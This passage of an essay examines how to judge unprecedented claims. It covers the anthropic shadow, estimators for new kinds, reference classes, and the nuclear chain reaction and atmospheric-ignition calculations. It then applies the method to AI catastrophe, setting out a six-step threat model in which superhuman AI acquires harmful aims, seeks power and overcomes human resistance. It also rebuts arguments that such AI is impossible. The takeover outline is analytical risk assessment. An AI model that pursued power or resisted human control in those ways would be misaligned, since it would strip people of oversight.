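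They also conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. Their bound shows only that natural risks are small, so this conclusion needs separate evidence. Their evidence includes John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If one such war in a thousand would end in extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. They admit that this part of their argument is much more speculative.

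### The anthropic shadow

Using survival as evidence has another possible problem. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study the record. Any observer will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous its past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom 2010) argues that this makes estimates of extinction risk based on the historical record too low.

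Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which each million years has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 histories covering a million years, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but only 50 of those 500 leave survivors. So only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 1 in 11, will find an eruption in their past. If they use this frequency to estimate the chance of an eruption, their estimate will be 5.5 times too low. The error is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

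Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence, because humanity's survival is itself a reason to think that eruptions are rare. Suppose that humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among histories with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1/2 as if it is 1/11. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable if the chance is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. Together, these facts favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency was a good guide to the chance of an eruption.

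Thomas argues that our survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, even though we could not have observed anything else. Imagine a Martian named Jill, who studies the Earth's history from a planet in no danger. She could have discovered that humanity had died out, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence. A human who knows everything Jill knows about the two planets has the same evidence about eruptions. The only difference is that he knows he is the human and she knows she is the Martian, and it is hard to see how this could bear on volcanoes.

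The comparison with ordinary sampling errors is less helpful than it looks. Catching only large fish in a net with six-inch holes is normally no evidence about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that they lived to 100, but would learn a lot if he had chosen them at random when they were young.

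Thomas's argument seems right to methodologically cautious readers only if they accept his view of how to reason about one's own identity, a view he acknowledges is controversial.

The shadow makes only a modest practical difference, though. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated their limits assuming that it is real. The correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two if becoming a species that can study its own past depends on a single chance event. It can be much larger if that step always takes nearly 200,000 years, but the researchers find this implausible, since some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

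They also checked their limits against records that our existence hardly affects. A typical mammal species has at most about a 1.8 in a million chance of dying out each year, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Both rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year.

### New instances and new kinds

An event can be unprecedented in its details but still be of a familiar kind. If a river has flood records for 99 years and nothing about the climate or the river has changed, there is a 1 in 100 chance that next year's flood will be the highest yet. Such a flood would be unprecedented, but the rain and snowmelt that cause it would be familiar. A flood caused by the failure of a dam built last year would be new in a more important way, because the old records contain no dam failures.

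Records can even help to estimate how often new kinds will turn up. Suppose a naturalist has caught 200 moths of 31 species, and has caught 12 of those species only once. The Good-Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, takes the share of the catch that consists of such single specimens:

P(next moth is a new species) ≈ 12/200 = 6%

Each species a collector has caught only once was recently new to her, so having many of them suggests that more new species are coming. If she had caught every species dozens of times, the estimated chance that her next catch is a new species would be zero, which is too confident but roughly right.

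Another estimator goes back to a rule by the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, and the geneticist Warren Ewens later derived it for genetic variants. After n observations, the estimated chance that the next one is of a new kind is θ/(n + θ), where θ is larger for more varied populations. If θ is 10, we would expect about 31 species among 200 moths, so that value fits this catch. The chance that the next moth is a new species is then 10/210, or about 5%. The chance of at least one new species in the next 50 moths is about 89%.

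This does not make any particular new species likely. The naturalist should expect about two new species among those 50 moths. If 500 uncaught species live in the region and are equally common, each has about a 0.4% chance of being among the 50. Someone who argues that we should expect a particular surprise because the future will bring surprises is treating the 89% as if it applied to one particular species. To give one species a higher probability than the others, she needs a specific reason, such as a report that it is breeding in the next valley.

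These estimators also work only if the causes stay the same. If she moves her trap from a wood to a marsh, she can no longer use the old catch to estimate how often she will find something new.

### The reference class problem

Whether an event has a precedent depends on how we describe it. A reference class is the set of past cases from which we take a frequency, and a single case belongs to many classes. Mayer notes that someone could defend using frequencies in the turkey's case by counting Thanksgivings instead of days. For turkeys raised for dinner, death is rare when we count by day but usual when we count by Thanksgiving.

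Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a case where the difficulty remains even though the figures are exact. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. The crowd includes ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data. This rules out the whole crowd but doesn't settle whether to use scouts or Canadians, since neither group contains the other and there are no other Canadian scouts to provide data.

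Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every serious interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as credences. A Bayesian can assign a single probability in Alfred's case, but she still has to decide how much each frequency should influence it.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models fit all the existing data equally well, but one predicts that 20% of a certain group of 500 patients will return within twelve weeks and the other predicts 60%. If the hospital then counts 290 returns, the first model is clearly wrong about this group, and its makers can correct it. Two models therefore can't go on disagreeing about many patients while fitting the data equally well. But this method requires many cases, so it doesn't help with an event that has never happened before.

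When a claim has no close precedent, what we know about causes can often help. Suppose engineers plan the first road tunnel to float beneath the surface of a fjord, anchored to the bottom by cables. It has no precedents as a floating tunnel, but it has thousands as a tunnel and hundreds as a floating structure. If 1% of road tunnels flood within 20 years and 10% of floating bridges break loose, the estimated risk is ten times higher if we class it with the bridges than if we class it with the tunnels.

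The engineers can use both records. The tunnel's walls could leak as other tunnels' walls do, so the record of tunnels is relevant to that risk. Its cables could break as those of floating bridges do, but waves are weaker below the surface, so 10% is probably too high for that risk. Adding the two risks gives at most 11%. Neither record includes a collision with a submarine, so the engineers have to estimate that risk from the traffic in the fjord and the strength of the tunnel's walls.

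## The three grounds applied to two nuclear predictions

Two predictions about nuclear energy had even less precedent than the floating tunnel. One was that people would release the energy of atomic nuclei on a large scale through a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits makes others split. The other was that a nuclear explosion would set the Earth's atmosphere on fire. Both sounded like science fiction, and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel before the First World War. But only the prediction about the atmosphere conflicted with established physics.

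### The chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science not to expect power from atoms. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of the meeting in *Nature*, calls such expectations "the merest moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a more careful version, in which Rutherford limited his claim to present means and present knowledge.

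On those terms he was right. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, accelerating the protons took about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

No law of physics ruled out doing better. Physicists had known since about 1903 that atoms contain an enormous store of energy, but they had no way to get it out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, explains that nuclei of middling weight are the most tightly bound, so breaking a very heavy nucleus into two or three pieces releases energy. According to Badash and colleagues, the measurements available before 1939 were good enough to show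 this.

Rutherford also had an argument from precedent. He assured a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The planet's survival is good evidence that ordinary rock doesn't blow up by itself, but weak evidence about purified uranium stacked among blocks of graphite, which had never occurred in nature. There was also a precedent that nobody knew about until 1972, when French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had run as natural reactors about two billion years ago without destroying the planet.

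Rutherford's remark set the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thinking. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) writes that he was crossing a street in London when he saw how a chain reaction could work. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, one split would lead to two, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

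Szilard now had a mechanism but no suitable element. He suspected beryllium, because a wrong published figure for the mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. His 1934 patent application also mentioned uranium and thorium. He wanted to test all 92 known elements but couldn't raise the £2,000 he needed, and the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Indium, a later candidate, also failed. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

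Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed. This would be a fair argument if physicists had searched thoroughly for a mechanism and found none, but their search had not been thorough. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) explains that Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nuclei might be breaking up, but hardly anyone took notice.

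In the same month that Szilard gave up, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission, and that the split had released about 200 million electronvolts.

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he realised that the fragments should give off neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two pieces of a uranium nucleus start out with about a dozen too many. But a fragment can also correct the imbalance by beta decay, which turns a neutron into a proton, so nobody knew how many neutrons would come out.

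Fermi's reaction, as Szilard remembered it, was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by "remote" he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi was guessing at a quantity that nobody had measured. His guess was reasonable, if perhaps a little low given the surplus neutrons, but "Nuts!" was a poor way to describe a 10% chance.

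Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn aimed these at uranium and looked for fast neutrons, which could come only from fission. They found them in one afternoon.

A chain reaction could still have failed. The Smyth Report's second chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*, explains that neutrons can escape, or uranium or impurities can absorb them without fission, and the reaction stops if these losses exceed the surplus from fission. Fermi and Szilard first hoped to use uranium and water, until George Placzek showed them that the combination would waste too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite. Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, made of uranium and graphite, on 2 December 1942.

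### Igniting the atmosphere

That summer Edward Teller had noticed that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more energy and heat the neighbouring air, and the fire might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. According to Ord, further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the fire could not spread. It had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

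Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in 1946. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss happens when fast electrons swerve past nuclei and emit radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the gain and the loss over a wide range of temperatures. Wherever they were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the fire more likely to spread. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that nearly every collision between nuclei with enough energy would produce a reaction, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts each time.

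The losses still exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and just above 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because a smaller ball would not stop the fast particles that fusion produces. This would take the energy from splitting every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, while the Hiroshima bomb split about one kilogram. In a ball that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy, which would increase the losses.

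The physicists allowed a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a fire. Even if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

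Both predictions depended on whether a reaction would produce enough to keep itself going. In January 1939, the number of neutrons per uranium fission could reasonably have been high enough or too low, and no law favoured either answer. For air, even the most dangerous values the physicists could justify were too low to sustain a reaction. Anyone who believed the air would ignite had to believe that the physicists had misunderstood how hot gases radiate or had overlooked a reaction.

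Precedent helped little in either case. The atmosphere had survived for billions of years, but no nuclear bomb had ever gone off in it. There have been more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since 1945. The rule of succession, applied to that record alone, would still give a chance of about 1 in 500 that the next one ignites the atmosphere, whereas physics justifies a far lower probability.

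### The chance that a reassuring calculation is wrong

How much more confidence depends on how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

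P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. In the same way, the possibility that a theory is wrong limits how low our credence in a conflicting claim should be.

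One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. One safety argument for a particle accelerator put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year, but it had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

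Some physicists have offered far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the argument behind such a figure was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would still be 10⁻¹².

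The bomb designers later made a serious mistake of this kind. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and the bomb yielded 15. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers' theory was sound, but their model left out a reaction. The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more.

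Ord thinks we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error in a calculation like the one about the atmosphere, and he doubts that the wartime physicists met this standard. They worked in secret, without outside reviewers, and they wanted the bomb to work. The yield of Castle Bravo was more than double the prediction, and an error that large would exceed a safety margin of 1.6.

The comparison is a little unfair to the atmospheric calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted an accurate estimate, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger, and their margin was that small only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach. But overestimating the reactions in a calculation doesn't help if the calculation omits a dangerous one, as the one for Castle Bravo did.

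A flaw in a calculation also doesn't make the disaster likely. If the argument fails, people should return to roughly the credence they had without it. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. The calculation mattered for Teller's worry because that worry had a plausible mechanism.

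Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion can raise the estimate far more than lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. This answers the objection that doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. The same formula lowers an estimate that is very close to 1, so an argument that disaster is nearly certain should be discounted in the same way. In both cases, a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses reduces this doubt.

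### Credences at three dates

We can put rough numbers on both predictions. Late in 1933, a physicist who knew of Szilard's idea could have divided the chain reaction into three steps. Suppose she gave a 30% chance that neutrons can split some element and release energy, a 50% chance that, if they can, each split produces enough neutrons, and a 70% chance that, if both are true, engineers could arrange the material to keep the reaction going. Her credence in a large-scale chain reaction would have been 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 10%. Each later discovery settled one of the steps.

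Suppose a physicist's credence in ignition was 1% when Teller described the mechanism, and that she would return to 1% if the calculations turned out to be flawed. If she gave the first calculations a 1% chance of a serious flaw, her credence should have fallen to about 1 in 10,000. If the fuller calculation of 1946 reduced that chance to 0.1%, her credence should have fallen to about 1 in 100,000. All the credences in the table are illustrative.

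| Prediction | Date | Credence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale chain reaction | Late 1933 | 10% | Szilard has a mechanism but no suitable element |
| Large-scale chain reaction | January 1939 | 35% | Hahn and Strassmann's results show that uranium splits |
| Large-scale chain reaction | March 1939 | 70% | Szilard and Zinn detect the neutrons |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Summer 1942 | 1% | Teller describes a mechanism |
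| Ignition of the atmosphere | Later in 1942 | 1 in 10,000 | The first calculations show that the fire would not spread |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 1946 | 1 in 100,000 | A fuller calculation uses deliberately dangerous assumptions |

As far as anyone knew, a chain reaction was as unprecedented in March 1939 as in 1933, but the credence it deserved had risen sevenfold.

According to a 1959 article by Pearl Buck, as described in Nautilus, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below 3 in a million. On the assumptions used here, the calculations could have met that limit only if the chance of a serious flaw in them was below 3 in 10,000, a demanding standard for a few physicists working in a hurry.

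### Combining the grounds

A claim about a new kind of thing usually lacks both a precedent and a known mechanism. Lowering its odds once for each often counts the same fact twice, because people seldom look for the mechanism of something they have never seen.

Suppose someone claims that a rare mineral glows when crushed. If the claim is true, there is an 80% chance that somebody would have seen the glow by now. If somebody had, there is a 90% chance that mineralogists would have explained it, but if nobody had, the chance is only 10%. In fact nobody has seen a glow, and nobody knows of a mechanism. The correct factor for the two facts together is:

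P(no precedent | H) × P(no mechanism | H and no precedent) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

This lowers a credence of 50% to about 15%. Someone who treats the two facts as independent will instead multiply 0.2 by 0.26, the overall probability that the mechanism is unknown if the claim is true. The resulting factor of about 0.05 lowers the same credence to about 5%.

Conflict with a theory can overlap with the other grounds in the same way. Anyone who has already lowered her credence in the EmDrive because it conflicts with the conservation of momentum shouldn't lower it again because the mechanism is missing. In 1933 the chain reaction lacked both a precedent and a suitable element, largely because the neutron had been discovered less than two years earlier, so the two gaps together justified lowering credence only once.

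A similar mistake is to lower one's credence in a conclusion because of doubts already counted in the probabilities of its steps. Suppose someone in 1933 accepts the three steps and their probabilities, which give a credence of 10%. She then objects that a weapon able to destroy a city is an extraordinary claim, and divides by 100 to get 0.1%. But she gave the first step only 30% because nobody had ever seen such an element. If all three steps were true, the energy would be available, however astonishing the result.

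Her astonishment could still be useful if it made her look for a step she had left out, such as finding a government willing to pay for the bomb. She should give that step its own probability. If she had evidence against the conclusion itself, as Rutherford thought he had in the Earth's long survival, she should ask which step it made less likely. The Earth's survival is evidence against a chain reaction in natural ore, but hardly any evidence against one in a reactor.

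Each step's probability must also be conditional on the earlier steps, as it is here. Otherwise the estimate can be too low, as with cold fusion, where one unknown process might have met every requirement. The estimate is also too low if it includes only one of several routes to the conclusion. Placzek's objection ruled out uranium with water, but uranium with graphite worked, and Ord points out that the Manhattan Project succeeded with both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb. If two routes are independent and each has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%.

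## AI risk claims said to contradict established science

The argument that AI may kill humanity or permanently take control from it also has steps, and we can examine them one at a time, as with the chain reaction. The argument concerns superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. It makes six claims:

1. Machines can surpass people at nearly all cognitive work.
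2. AI can speed up its own development.
3. Capable systems can have harmful aims.
4. Such systems would tend to seek power.
5. They could overcome human resistance.
6. The result could be extinction or permanent loss of human control.

The science writer Michael Shermer objects that doomsday scenarios need a long series of steps, and that the failure of any step would prevent the disaster. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes him in its survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Shermer is right that uncertainty accumulates across the steps. If each of the six claims has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is about 53%. If each has a 50% probability, it is under 2%. But the argument doesn't need the second claim, because people might build superhuman AI without AI's help, only more slowly.

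Most of the 35 or so objections to AI risk in Yampolskiy's survey don't appeal to any scientific law. People say, for example, that superhuman AI is far away or that we could switch it off. A few of the objections are that some step in the argument for AI risk is impossible. If established science did rule out a step, it would deserve no more credence than the EmDrive.

No theorem of mathematics or law of physics is about superhuman AI, so a critic who uses one to argue against an AI risk claim also needs a premise that connects it to AI. Proved theorems are almost never false, so the premise is more likely to be wrong, as Kelvin's assumptions about the Earth and the Sun were. In practice, credence in the claim can be as high as the probability that the premise is false. If the premise has a 60% chance of being true, that limit is 40%.

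### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. If a formal system is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, it can't prove some true statements of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct one, which amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved that statement, the statement would be false, and the system could also prove its denial. A consistent system therefore can't prove the statement, so the statement is true.

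The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. As *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) summarises his reasoning, every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so there is a statement that it can't prove but that we can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that mathematical insight depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

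The weak premise in the argument from Gödel's theorem is that we can see that the system's unprovable statement is true. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that we can show only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional too. A system able to match a human mathematician would be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent. Mathematicians also make mistakes and correct them later, so a program that reasoned as they do would make mistakes too. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how intelligent such a program could be.

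*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* gives a different reply to Lucas, that an artificial intelligence is a subject that uses the computer rather than the computer itself. This doesn't help, because the AI's behaviour would still come from a program, and Lucas could apply his argument to the program.

Even if Lucas were right about minds, the first claim could still be true, because designing a vaccine or breaking into a computer network does not require proving the Gödel statement for one's own reasoning. A machine could be worse than people at that task and still be better at nearly everything else.

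Löb's theorem, a related result listed in the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), does not contradict the second claim. It implies that a consistent formal system can't prove its own general reliability, so an AI that reasoned only by formal proof couldn't prove that a successor with the same logic would never go wrong. But it could test the successor, as engineers test machines they can't prove safe. No theorem prevents people or machines from building something more capable than themselves. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which its programmers could not have done.

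### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematical model can adequately capture. Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one case's average over a long time matches the average across many cases.

A gamble shows how a process can fail to be ergodic. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But in the long run a single player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss together multiply her money by 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round. Someone who studied only the average over many players would expect her to get rich.

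Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. The accuracy of a program that has learned from examples is guaranteed only if new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. They argue that this condition always fails because people and societies keep changing in ways that past data don't capture.

They are right that the guarantee fails, but a program can do well without one. People have no such guarantee either, yet a doctor trained on past diseases can still recognise that a patient has something new and work out what to do. So changing conditions do not make intelligent behaviour impossible for everything that learns from the past.

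Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the doctor is herself a complex system, whereas a computer only runs a model, and they do hold that human abilities depend on the working of the entire system. But they would then have to assume that a machine can match an ability only by modelling the whole system that produces it in people. Machines do arithmetic and play chess without modelling that system, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not show that they would need to model it for other work.

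Defenders of general AI sometimes reply that a computer could in principle simulate the brain, because it could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith have good answers to this. The principle is an unproven conjecture, and nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. They also point out that a well-known theorem about neural networks shows only that a large enough network can represent any fixed continuous function over a bounded range, not that training will find the right network.

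These answers defeat two arguments that general AI is possible, but they don't show that it is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical and say that they don't claim a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew its equations. They claim that we can't obtain the equations, which is a prediction about what researchers will fail to find, and no law of nature supports it. Evolution produced human brains without anyone writing down equations for them.

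Landgrebe and Smith's earlier predictions have not held up well. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they said it is mathematically impossible for a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Someone could still defend the claim by setting a demanding standard for "full generality", but it would then give little reason to doubt that AI could surpass people at most work. By 2026 they acknowledged that language models are very effective at software engineering when people review their output carefully.

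### Theorems about learning

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they called a formal proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails.

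Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She must find a program of limited length that responds suitably to new situations noticeably more often than chance would. They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia theorem is that it is intractable.

They prove this by showing that a method for solving AI-by-Learning could also solve a problem that computer scientists already regard as intractable. In that problem, each input is labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. A method for AI-by-Learning would reveal the answer, because it would return a program that beat chance if a perfect one existed and couldn't do so otherwise.

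Guerzhoy objects that the labels in this second problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, whereas human behaviour follows particular patterns. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people see have the regular structure of natural images. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might still fail on arbitrary labels, such as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. So van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew, and not that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned.

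He shows the mistake by replacing human behaviour with photographs. The same proof would imply that learning to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

Someone could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers people who carry out complicated algorithms. He replies that they mostly use pen and paper, so the data could include their intermediate steps, and that the algorithms probably already exist as computer code. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. But even a repaired theorem would leave the first claim open, because the AI catastrophe argument doesn't need AI to be human-like or to learn only from records of human behaviour.

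According to the no-free-lunch theorems, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees the first nine digits of a string of ten 0s and 1s and has to predict the last. Among all 1,024 possible strings, each sequence of nine digits is followed once by 0 and once by 1, so every method of prediction is right exactly half the time.

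This would count against superhuman AI only if real problems were spread evenly over all possible ones, and in that case people couldn't learn anything either. Real strings of digits, such as temperature readings or bank balances, have regularities that some methods exploit better than others. The theorems do rule out a learner that beats every rival on every possible problem, but a superhuman AI would only need to beat people on the problems that people care about.

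Theorems cited in support of the AI catastrophe argument need the same scrutiny. *Impossibility Results in AI* also lists results according to which nobody could contain or predict a superhuman AI. For example, Alan Turing's work implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether running it would harm people. But engineers only need to judge the program they have built, and they can choose designs that are easier to check.

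### The mathematical results of 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. djbinder describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems by the end of 2026.

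On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions to conjectures.

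Larger results followed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced proofs of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, and the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

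These results are strong evidence against one version of Penrose's view, that finding deep new proofs takes an insight no program can have. Suppose someone in 2024 gave that version a credence of 30%, and thought a release like OpenAI's had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by the end of 2026 if that version was true and a 1 in 10 chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 1/100, so her credence should have fallen to about 0.4% after the release. But the results don't affect Lucas's claim that people can see truths that a given formal system can't prove. A proof checked in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, so such a proof is equally probable whether or not Lucas was right.

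Mathematicians' reactions suggest that the proofs were more than routine searches. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". Both used a technique from his own work in places he hadn't expected. Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the October results, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". He based that judgment on expert knowledge, but it was knowledge of how fast people prove theorems.

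The mathematical results also undermine one of Landgrebe and Smith's replies to evidence about AI's abilities. They argue that models score well on standard tests partly because the answers were in their training data. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems and signs that models had memorised some of the solutions. The audit is a good reason to distrust that test, but memorisation can't explain how a model produced a proof that nobody had found before.

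Landgrebe and Smith could still say that mathematics isn't a complex system, because a proof follows fixed rules and no such rules describe how people respond to one another. This is fair, so the proofs are much weaker evidence about whether AI could run a company or win a war. Some evidence comes from subjects without such fixed rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents analysing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, but the agents produced possible mechanisms for scientists to test.

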